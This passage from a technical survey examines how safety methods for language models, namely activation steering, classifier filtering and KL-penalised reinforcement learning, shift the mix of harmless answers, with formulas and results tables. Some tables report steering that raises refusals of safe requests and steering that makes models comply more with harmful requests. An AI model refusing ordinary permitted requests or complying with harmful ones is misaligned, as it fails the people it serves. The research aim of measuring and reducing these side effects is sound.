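On text generated by GPT-3, the invariant classifiers showed no significant improvement when the researchers chose the penalty's strength using only training data. When they chose it using samples of the GPT-3 text, one method's calibration error fell clearly on one of two datasets, from 0.32 to 0.21. Its F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, rose only from 0.14 to 0.18, well within the variation between runs. The researchers didn't measure false alarms by group, so it is unclear whether invariant training would restore any group's lost share of the text.

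Changing the classifier's threshold is easier, but Achara and Chhabra found that this could make outcomes more or less fair. Setting target shares, as in Generation with Distributional Control, can directly correct a fall in mentions. In the story example, making each accepted crime story 25 percent more likely relative to the other genres would return crime to 21.1 percent. The 36 wrongly rejected stories would still be missing, and if they were the only ones in their dialect, the restored share would include no stories in that dialect.

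## Side effects of steering internal activations

Activation steering pushes the model's internal states in a fixed direction, which researchers compute beforehand from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Unlike filtering and token-level steering, it doesn't require anything to evaluate text while the model writes. It takes little compute and is easy to switch on or off, but nothing in the procedure preserves the relative frequencies of harmless answers.

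### Computing and applying a direction

A model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. The usual way to steer has four steps:

1. Collect examples that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as refusals of harmful requests and compliant answers to the same requests.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations at a chosen layer.
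3. Subtract the average activation for the unwanted examples from the average for the wanted ones.
4. During generation, add a multiple of the result to the activation at that layer.

With h for the activation, v for the direction and α for the strength,

v = average h(wanted) − average h(unwanted), and h′ = h + αv

A steering direction computed from two sets of examples captures every difference between them. Refusals tend to be shorter and more apologetic than compliant answers, so a direction meant to represent harmlessness may also represent brevity and apology.

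Exact filtering starts from a desired distribution over answers and derives a rule for each token. Activation steering starts from the rule, and the distribution is whatever comes out. The effect is easiest to see at the last hidden state, where MISVO also intervenes. There the model scores each token by combining the state with a list of weights for that token, u. Leaving aside the rescaling that many models apply first, steering gives

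q(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) × exp[α(u·v)]

This looks like the exponential tilt with u·v in place of the value function. But u·v measures how far the token's weights line up with the direction and doesn't depend on whether the answer will end safely. Suppose two openings of a harmless answer are equally likely and both always end safely. Exact filtering leaves each at 50 percent. If u·v is 0 for one opening and 0.5 for the other, steering raises the second opening's share to 73 percent at α = 2 and 95 percent at α = 6. Steering at an earlier layer has no such simple formula, because the later layers transform the change.

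### Overlapping directions and excessive strength

One common explanation for side effects is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The concepts' directions then have to overlap, so moving an activation along one also moves it along others, and this unwanted movement grows with the steering strength α. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) consider this the simplest explanation for the side effects they measured in *SteeringSafety*, but present it only as a hypothesis.

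Strong steering can also produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-chat-7b towards harmlessness. At the highest strength, 0.75, the success rate of a strong attack fell from 92 to 74 percent, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.53 to 4.67. Most of that loss came when the strength rose from 0.5 to 0.75. Preference training that drew half its data from the same examples achieved a better balance, with an attack success rate of 78 percent and an MT-Bench score of 6.43.

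More selective directions don't necessarily solve the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands, which researchers hope correspond to single concepts. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature that made Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more often, and held it at a high value throughout generation:

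| Measure | Unsteered | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The extra refusals of safe requests don't explain the lower benchmark scores, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. Steering with a feature for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more than steering with the refusal feature. It made the model bring up philosophy in unrelated answers and invent facts, including that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore seem to come from this way of steering rather than from a conflict between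 safety and ability. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, and its MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 59.1 percent.

Steering can change what a model writes about even when the text stays fluent. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When they asked the models for any sentence, at least 94 percent of the outputs had the right tense and were well formed. But the average similarity in meaning between steered and unsteered sentences was only 0.56, compared with 0.69 when the models were asked to repeat a given sentence and 0.77 when they were asked to change its tense or aspect. The researchers used greedy decoding, so sampling noise did not affect these comparisons.

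Their examples also suggest that steering reduces variety. Given three wordings of the request, the unsteered Llama wrote about a sunset, a bright sky and a company's background checks. When steered towards the present tense, it began all three sentences with "I am a 25-year-old", although the present tense doesn't require that subject. Three sentences are too few to show how often this happens. Steering just before the verb could change the tense and leave the rest of the sentence intact, while late or prolonged steering could change the topic or break the sentence.

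### Shifts in bias, honesty and politics

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on the assistant versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three of the methods (DIM, ACE and CAA) use a difference of averages, and two (PCA and LAT) use the direction along which the contrasting examples vary most. The methods also differ in where they intervene and in whether they add the direction or remove the activation's component along it.

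The benchmark's 18 datasets cover nine areas: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. The researchers steered behaviours in the first five areas and measured changes in all nine. They measured side effects as "entanglement", the square root of the average squared change in scores outside the target area. An entanglement of 10 percent could mean that every score changed by 10 points, or that one score in nine changed by 30 points and the rest did not change.

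Social behaviours, moral judgement and political judgement shifted most, by more than 10 percent on Llama and about 5 percent on the other models. In the worst case, social behaviour worsened by 76 percent. Interventions that weakened refusals also lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26 percent. Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2 percent in every case, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

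In the political test, a model chooses whether to agree with a left-leaning or a right-leaning statement, and its share of left-leaning choices is compared with the unsteered model's. Steering against hallucination shifted choices by up to 25 points to the right and up to 28 points to the left. Steering to stop models contradicting a text they had been given reduced hallucination in both Gemma and Llama, but it moved Gemma left and Llama right. The conference's abstract of *SteeringSafety* gives a smaller range, from 21 percent to the right to 19 percent to the left, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but both versions report shifts in both directions.

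Side effects also varied between methods with the same goal. When the researchers steered Llama against unsupported claims, PCA also reduced contradictions of the given text, while CAA increased them.

By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the next-token distribution after ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence on average. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. The check can still miss large political shifts. If a model's agreement with one side of a two-way question rises from 50 to 70 percent, the KL divergence is below 0.09 nats in either order, so the shift would pass even if every prompt in the check were such a question.

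### Forecasting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, investigated whether developers can predict side effects before they steer. They first measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using a list of 67 that ranges from conciseness to refusal. Steering reliably produced the intended change for 52 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. For each of these, the researchers did the following:

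1. Find the range of strengths at which the text stays intact.
2. Generate four answers to each of 96 prompts at five strengths within that range.
3. Have another model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.
4. Fit a straight line to show how each score changes with strength.

The slopes form a "cross-effect matrix", with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Building it took about 128,000 answers per model. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

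A single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in the matrix. It ranged from terse answers to answers that showed more initiative and explained more. Answer length explained at most 19 percent of the effects, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Developers often check whether two directions are similar to predict whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. This check can't work fully because similarity is symmetric and the effects of steering aren't. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best similarity measure explained only 23 percent of the variation in these effects. A direction's similarity to the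 refusal direction also failed to predict its effect on refusal.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only unsteered answers. They train a linear probe, r, to recognise each behaviour from activations at a later layer, and a linear map, W, to predict those activations from the ones at the steering layer. The forecast for the effect of direction v on a behaviour is (Wv)·r. The table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of steering a behaviour when the researchers held back that behaviour's steering results. A correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance.

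| Method | Needs steered answers? | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the written definitions | No | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Similarity of directions | No | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The same, adjusted for uneven spread | No | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | No | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | No | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect on each behaviour | Yes | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
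| Probe on real steered activations | Yes | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour's effects | Yes | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement between two halves of the measurements | Yes | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast is the best method that needs no steered answers, but it still falls far short of the measurements' reliability. It is more useful for predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease than by how much. Among the top tenth of predicted effects, it got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The size of an effect depends mainly on which behaviour is affected, so the average effect on each behaviour in earlier steering experiments predicted the largest effects better than the forecast did.

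These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could reliably detect. They also depend on the judge model. A second model's scores largely matched the judge's, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours.

### Steering against stereotypes

Steering can appear to succeed while changing the wrong outputs. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The proposed hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes activations vary more unevenly across directions, which makes separate behaviours harder to steer independently.

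An overall bias score can hide this failure. StereoSet, one of the benchmarks in *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), includes an unrelated sentence among the model's three options. In this invented example, the bias score is the stereotyped share of the related answers:

| Model | Stereotyped | Not stereotyped | Unrelated | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62.5% |
| Steering suppresses stereotypes | 42% | 38% | 20% | 52.5% |
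| Steering suppresses unrelated answers | 50% | 45% | 5% | 52.6% |

The two steered models look equally fair, but the second gives stereotyped answers as often as before.

Steering can also remove a stereotype by making the text meaningless. In an example from *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a steered model continued "Women are not suitable for" with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". The paper counts both less stereotyped text and a change of context as successful mitigation, so a high success rate could partly reflect text that went off topic or stopped making sense.

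### Steering only flagged prompts

If a classifier decides which prompts need steering, the distribution of answers to all other prompts doesn't change. Stickland and colleagues tried two classifiers. A simple one that reads the model's activations left 80 percent of ordinary MT-Bench requests unsteered, and Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, left all of them unsteered. On a set of adversarial and sensitive prompts, they flagged 67 and 70 percent, respectively. Some of the unflagged prompts weren't clearly harmful, but the others would get no protection from steering. Compared with constant steering, steering only the flagged prompts made the model slightly less robust and much more helpful.

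The side effects then fall on prompts that the classifier flags by mistake. If it overreacts to identity words, as many toxicity classifiers do, harmless questions about the groups those words name will get distorted answers. When Siu and colleagues steered against bias, the steering also switched on too often, because their test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions they had used for calibration. For hallucination, selective steering was usually the most effective option and added little entanglement, but in one case it made Llama more biased and less accurate on moral questions.

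Stickland and colleagues also trained the model to tolerate steering by minimising KL(steered‖original) on harmless prompts. The steering is still applied after training, whereas distillation from a steered model builds its effect into the weights. At the highest steering strength, the attack success rate was still 74 percent, but the MT-Bench score rose from 4.67 to 5.17.

### Adapting the strength

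A fixed steering strength can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the strength separately at each layer and token. They record activations on prompts where the model already behaves as desired, and draw a boundary around the central 95 percent of them. During generation, they use the largest strength that keeps the steered activation inside the boundary. If no strength would bring it inside, they use the one that brings it closest.

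The table averages their results over six models and three sets of open-ended prompts. The correction score is the share of unwanted answers that steering fixed, and is negative when steering made things worse. MERA is an earlier adaptive method that doesn't check whether activations stay in their usual range.

| Method | Correction score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
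| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

Steering too strongly can degrade a model's output. On one set of prompts, MERA steered Gemma-2-2B more than twice as strongly on average as the new method did. Perplexity was 18.1 with MERA and 7.9 with the new method, and one of MERA's answers broke down into repeated fragments. On the same prompts, however, a fixed strength of 1 gave lower perplexity than the new method on all six models and better correction on three.

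### Replacing the component that receives the steering

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, change part of the model so that steering it does less damage. They replace one of its internal blocks with a transcoder, a wider network in which only some units are active at a time. They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The training loss has three equally weighted parts:

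- **Target:** with steering on, the model should show the desired behaviour.
- **Protection:** with steering on, its answers to a set of protected prompts should stay close to the original model's.
- **Fidelity:** with steering off, all its answers should stay close to the original's.

The last two parts use KL(original‖modified), the order that penalises omissions more heavily. After training, the researchers discard the temporary vector and compute a new direction with any standard method.

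In the tests, the desired behaviour was willingness to accept correction, and the protected prompts were harmful requests. The table shows the results for a direction trained only on the desired behaviour. Compliance is the share of 1,073 harmful requests that the model fulfilled. The requests came from datasets that Yu and colleagues didn't use in training.

| Model | Measure | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | Replacement, unsteered | Replacement, steered |
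|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Accepts correction | 77.1% | 79.7% | 78.5% | 79.6% |
| | Compliance | 11.4% | 42.5% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accepts correction | 76.7% | 74.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| | Compliance | 17.2% | 20.4% | 16.3% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Accepts correction | 73.2% | 82.0% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| | Compliance | 10.9% | 35.0% | 11.1% | 12.9% |

The replacement removed most of the added compliance on both Gemma models and left Llama's compliance below its original level. But the replacement isn't a perfect copy. On Gemma-3-12B, it raised willingness to accept correction by 5 points before any steering, nearly half of the total 11-point gain. The protection term also covers only the behaviours developers include in it. Yu and colleagues protected responses to harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the replacement would prevent the political shifts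 that Siu and colleagues found.

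## Whether safety training aims at the same distribution as filtering

Safety training often uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The ideal result has an exact formula, and if the reward is a yes-or-no safety score, it is almost the distribution that exact filtering produces. The result can be very different with the rewards and shortcuts that developers use in practice.

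### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

Write p for the unmodified model, q for the trained one, r(y) for the reward of answer y and β for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

average reward under q − β × KL(q‖p)

The best possible q is

q*(y) = p(y) × exp[r(y)/β] / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this formula gives r(y) = β log[Z q*(y)/p(y)], and putting that into the objective turns it into

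β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

q* is therefore the unique optimum, as with the token-level tilt. It is the same exponential tilt, applied to whole answers with strength 1/β. Direct methods such as DPO, which learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, have the same optimum in theory.

Now let the reward be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The formula multiplies the probability of every safe answer by the same factor, so any two safe answers keep their old ratio, whatever the value of β. If the unmodified model answers safely with probability m, the share of unsafe answers that remains is (1 − m)/(m e^(1/β) + 1 − m). For the laboratory story, where m is 0.9, this gives:

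| Penalty strength β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers at the optimum | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.07% | 0.0005% |

As the penalty weakens, the optimum approaches exact filtering, but the penalty must stay above zero. At β = 0, every distribution over safe answers earns the maximum reward, including one that only repeats a single safe story. In theory, a tiny penalty is enough to single out the filtered distribution.

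### Training as conditioning

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The unmodified model is the prior, exp[r(y)/β] is the evidence that an answer is acceptable, and q* is the posterior. If the evidence is all or nothing, as with a rule that a chatbot must never swear, the posterior is the same distribution that exact filtering gives.

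On this view, developers choose which distribution they want and, separately, how to approximate it. Training approximates the posterior by adjusting the model's weights, while rejection sampling draws from the posterior directly. A bad result can come from choosing the wrong target or from approximating the right one poorly, and these problems need different fixes.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) build on this reading. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of text, and they count both prompting and fine-tuning with a KL penalty as ways to condition its predictions on an observation. They are less sure that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a form of conditioning.

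Conditioning has side effects because a predictor makes inferences from its observations. In one of their examples, a model that learns Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area might infer that he wanted to be near his family or, given that he grew up there, that there had been an earthquake. A model conditioned on harmless answers might similarly infer a cautious author and produce text that is more cautious in other ways. Exact filtering would cause the same shift, since cautious authors write more of the safe text. The hypothesis therefore makes the testable prediction that, for a given prompt, the relative frequency of two clearly safe answers should be the same before and after training.

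Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account leaves some observations unexplained. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The formula gives this relation if the unmodified model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, in which case the optimum for each β earns σ√(2 × KL) more than the unmodified model. But a model partway through training need not be the optimum for any β.

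### Graded rewards

Few reward functions give only two values. For any two answers, the optimum satisfies

q*(y₁)/q*(y₂) = [p(y₁)/p(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β]

so a small difference in reward can produce an enormous difference in probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that with β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e^100, or more than 10^43.

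Suppose a classifier gives two equally likely, harmless stories safety scores of 0.99 and 0.90. A filter that accepts everything above 0.5 leaves them equally likely. If training uses the score as the reward, the first story becomes 2.5 times as likely as the second when the penalty weight β is 0.1, and 8,100 times as likely when β is 0.01. With graded rewards, weakening the penalty therefore moves the optimum further from exact filtering.

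The same thing happens to whole categories. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives that a problem-solving strategy that starts with 10 percent of the probability ends up with at least 99 percent if its reward beats every other strategy's by at least 6.8 × β. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.068 is enough.

Some developers use the logarithm of a classifier's score s as the reward, as Mudgal and colleagues did for helpfulness and harmlessness. The optimal distribution is then proportional to p(y) × s(y)^(1/β). At β = 1, this matches the output of a filter that accepts each answer with probability equal to its score. At β = 0.1, the score is raised to the tenth power.

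### How a majority takes nearly everything

Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that if a share w of raters prefers A to B, A's reward exceeds B's by log[w/(1 − w)]. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analyses the KL-regularised optimum for a population with divided preferences.

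Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A, and the unmodified model gives A and B equal probability. The odds among raters are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises them to the tenth power, which gives 57.7 to 1, so A makes up 98.3 percent of the outputs. The table shows A's share for other majorities and penalties:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
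| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The effect often called preference collapse can occur even when the raters are honest, the reward model is accurate and the optimisation is perfect. It can also occur when both answers are safe, in which case exact filtering would have left each at 50 percent.

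Sharpening can be useful. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, much of it probably random error. Favouring the majority removes noise when raters disagree because some of them misread the question, but it removes a legitimate preference when they disagree because they like different kinds of story, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

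The same exponential applies to errors in the reward model. Suppose the unmodified model gives an answer with probability one in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 2 points. If rewards are otherwise equal and β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the answer's probability relative to other answers by e^20, about 485 million, so it makes up 99.8 percent of outputs. A filter that wrongly accepted the same answer would only multiply its probability by 1/m.

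Smaller errors also matter if they are systematic, like the lower scores for African-American English that Mire and colleagues found. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 points between otherwise identical answers would reduce the probability of the dialect versions, relative to the others, to about a seventh of what it was.

### How far real training falls short of its target

The rearranged objective also shows how far a model q scores below the optimum q*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that this shortfall exactly equals the penalty strength times KL(q‖q*). When the penalty is weak, a model can therefore be far from q* and still score almost as high.

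In the laboratory story example, with a yes-or-no reward and β = 0.01, the optimum is half mysteries, 30 percent romances and 20 percent comedies. A model that writes only the mysteries, in the same relative proportions as at the optimum, has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from it. Its training objective is therefore β times that, or 0.0069, below the maximum. Giving 0.7 more unsafe answers per hundred would lower the objective by about the same amount. Because losing every romance and comedy lowers it so little, noise or stopping training early could easily determine whether the model still writes them.

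The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. A filter that blocks an answer to one question doesn't affect the answers to other questions. Training can't guarantee this, because an update that discourages an answer to "How do I kill someone?" may also change the answer to "How do I kill a frozen program?" The penalty applies only to the prompts used in training. Korbak and colleagues note that the model may be unable to represent the posterior with any setting of its weights.

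How much shared weights matter probably depends on the training method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, argues that reinforcement learning may disturb old knowledge less than supervised training does, because it can move the outputs it samples towards the target and leave other parts of the distribution alone. The book illustrates this with a simplified distribution that has one peak for old knowledge and one for the new task. This shows a possible mechanism but doesn't measure what happens in a full-sized model.

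Supervised training on filtered answers has a simpler target because it has no reward scale or penalty to choose. GX-Chen and colleagues explain that imitating samples from a desired distribution minimises the KL divergence from that distribution to the model. If the samples come from the unmodified model and have passed a safety filter, the ideal result matches the filtered distribution exactly, although a finite sample can miss rare answers.

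A different way of imitating good answers lacks this property. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study training in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is given a correct answer. The copy assigns higher probability to answers that resemble the one it was given, which is usually a common one. Suppose one correct answer starts out twice as likely as another, and the demonstrations raise its log-probability by 1 nat more than the other's. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the optimum makes it about five times as likely as the other, and with β = 1 it is still 3.3 times as likely.

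### The dispute over variety

The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper seems to contradict Korbak and colleagues, who credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's variety. Both groups use the same formula for the optimum but disagree about what a good result would be.

GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. If a model writes 95 percent mysteries and 5 percent comedies, and all are equally good, the optimum keeps that ratio, which they count as a failure. Exact filtering would fail the same test. If the goal is fidelity to the original distribution, though, keeping the ratio is correct. Their other criticism, that small reward gaps lead to concentration, applies under either standard.

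Several other theorems concern training with no penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers don't always use an explicit one, relying instead on short training to keep the model near its start. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that without a penalty every distribution over correct answers is optimal. They then show how training picks one of them. The algorithm they study, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average:

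1. Common correct answers appear in the sample more often than rare ones.
2. They therefore receive more reinforcement, although each has the same reward.
3. The gap widens, so the next sample is even more uneven.
4. Rare answers stop appearing and can no longer gain. With groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 1 percent is missing from 92 percent of samples.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same feedback for idealised training without sampling noise. With a yes-or-no reward, their equation implies that the log ratio of two safe answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the unsafe share times the gap between those probabilities. If the safe answers hold 60 and 30 percent and the remaining 10 percent is unsafe, the rate is 0.03. Once the unsafe share has fallen to 1 percent, the rate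 is about 0.003. The pressure towards a single answer is strongest early in training and fades as the model becomes safe. This fading is not clear from the paper's description of collapse as inevitable.

Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty in the objective changes it by subtracting β log[q(y)/p(y)] from each answer's reward. This lowers the reward for answers that are more likely under q than under p and raises it for those that are less likely.

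In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a model with several equally good options and one bad one. They prove that training without a penalty settles on a single good option, while training with a penalty leaves the good options in their original proportions. In a small simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, GRPO likewise kept both of two equally rewarded regions at every penalty strength above zero.

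*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the original model could give keeps some probability. In the 60–40 example at β = 0.01, B keeps a probability of about 2 in 10^18, which satisfies the theorem although nobody would ever see B. Side by side, the results hardly conflict:

| Source | KL penalty | Rewards of the good answers | Result |
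|---|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Any | Equal | Original ratios remain |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Weak | Unequal | The best answer takes nearly everything |
| Dang, Baek and colleagues | Any | Equal | Training converges to the original ratios |
| Dang, Baek and colleagues | None | Equal | Training converges to one answer |
| Lochab and colleagues | None | Equal | Every mix is optimal, but training favours common answers |
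| Sinha and colleagues | None | Equal or unequal | Ratios between answers diverge |
| *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* | Any | Equal or unequal | No probability falls to zero |

Researchers still disagree about the role of the divergence's direction in mode collapse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the mode-seeking behaviour of KL(q‖target) and say that a penalty for leaving the original model doesn't stop collapse among high-reward answers. They derive the claim about mode-seeking for training without the penalty. They don't prove the claim about the penalty, and a theorem by Dang, Baek and colleagues contradicts it for equally rewarded answers. Li and colleagues' method adds a term that matches probabilities to rewards within each group of samples, and it raised solution quality on a set of optimisation problems from 40.1 to 43.9 percent. This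 result supports adding the term but doesn't identify the cause of the collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that mode-seeking matters mainly when a model is too inflexible to match its target, since a flexible model can come close under either direction of KL. They also show that reversing the penalty to KL(p‖q) still leaves equally rewarded answers in their old ratio. The reversed penalty is a problem for safety because it strongly discourages removing any output completely. In the laboratory example at β = 0.1, its optimum contains 0.9 percent unsafe stories, compared with 0.0005 percent under the usual penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the usual direction worked better in a mathematics test with a small Qwen model, probably because the reversed one kept more randomness than was useful for the task.

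Measurements suggest that a penalty can preserve variety, but how much it reduces the share of problems solved depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model at six penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.3. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept variety among correct answers at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5 percent of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the same penalty left variety at 0.10, and the model solved only 20.7 percent of problems. Another method, which replays earlier correct solutions, solved 81.6 percent of the MathIR problems but with even less variety (0.04).

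### Reward gained per unit of KL

If two methods reach the same reward, the one with the lower KL divergence from the unmodified model looks less invasive. In 2024, Mudgal and colleagues made this comparison using PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023. They compared training with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO) against controlled decoding and best-of-K (another name for best-of-N). They also tried a blockwise form of controlled decoding, which repeatedly draws several continuations of up to 32 tokens and keeps the one with the highest estimated value.

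When the reward was answer length, best-of-K and the blockwise method did best, token-level decoding came next, and the trained models did worst. The blockwise method needed 6 candidates to match best-of-K with 50. When a larger model judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, best-of-K again did best and the blockwise method came second, but token-level decoding did little better than the trained models. Combining DPO with blockwise decoding using 8 candidates matched or slightly beat blockwise decoding alone using 32.

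These rankings are evidence of a gap between trained models and their target, q*. No distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher expected reward than q*, so if best-of-K beats a trained model at equal KL, that model hasn't reached the optimum of its training objective. The length experiment is the clearest evidence, because its measure of success was almost the same as the reward. Mudgal and colleagues also used an upper bound for best-of-K's divergence, which put it at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

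The results are old, and newer experiments tend to measure different things. Entesari and colleagues' 2026 test of MISVO included best-of-256, but not at equal KL. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* and Nicolicioiu and colleagues compare correctness with variety, which shows more about lost answers than a KL figure does. It is unclear whether current training algorithms still trail best-of-K at equal KL.

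### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal composition

Two models at the same KL divergence from the original can write very different things. Suppose the safe laboratory stories are the starting point, and half of the stories in each genre have a first-person narrator:

| Model | Mystery | Romance | Comedy | KL from the original | Effective number of genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 2.8 |
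| Only mysteries | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| Mostly comedies | 10.5% | 16% | 73.5% | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| No first-person narrators | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.69 | 2.8 |

Slocum and colleagues' analysis explains why variety can differ so much here. The divergence is how improbable the new model's answers are, on average, under the original model, minus the new model's entropy. The comedy writer and the mystery writer have equal divergences because the comedy writer's stories are less typical but still fairly varied, while the mystery writer's are typical but have lost their variety.

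A very small KL divergence limits how much the composition can change. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so at 0.02 nats no category's share can change by more than 10 percentage points. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer restricts the change. Mudgal and colleagues' comparisons ran up to 10 nats.

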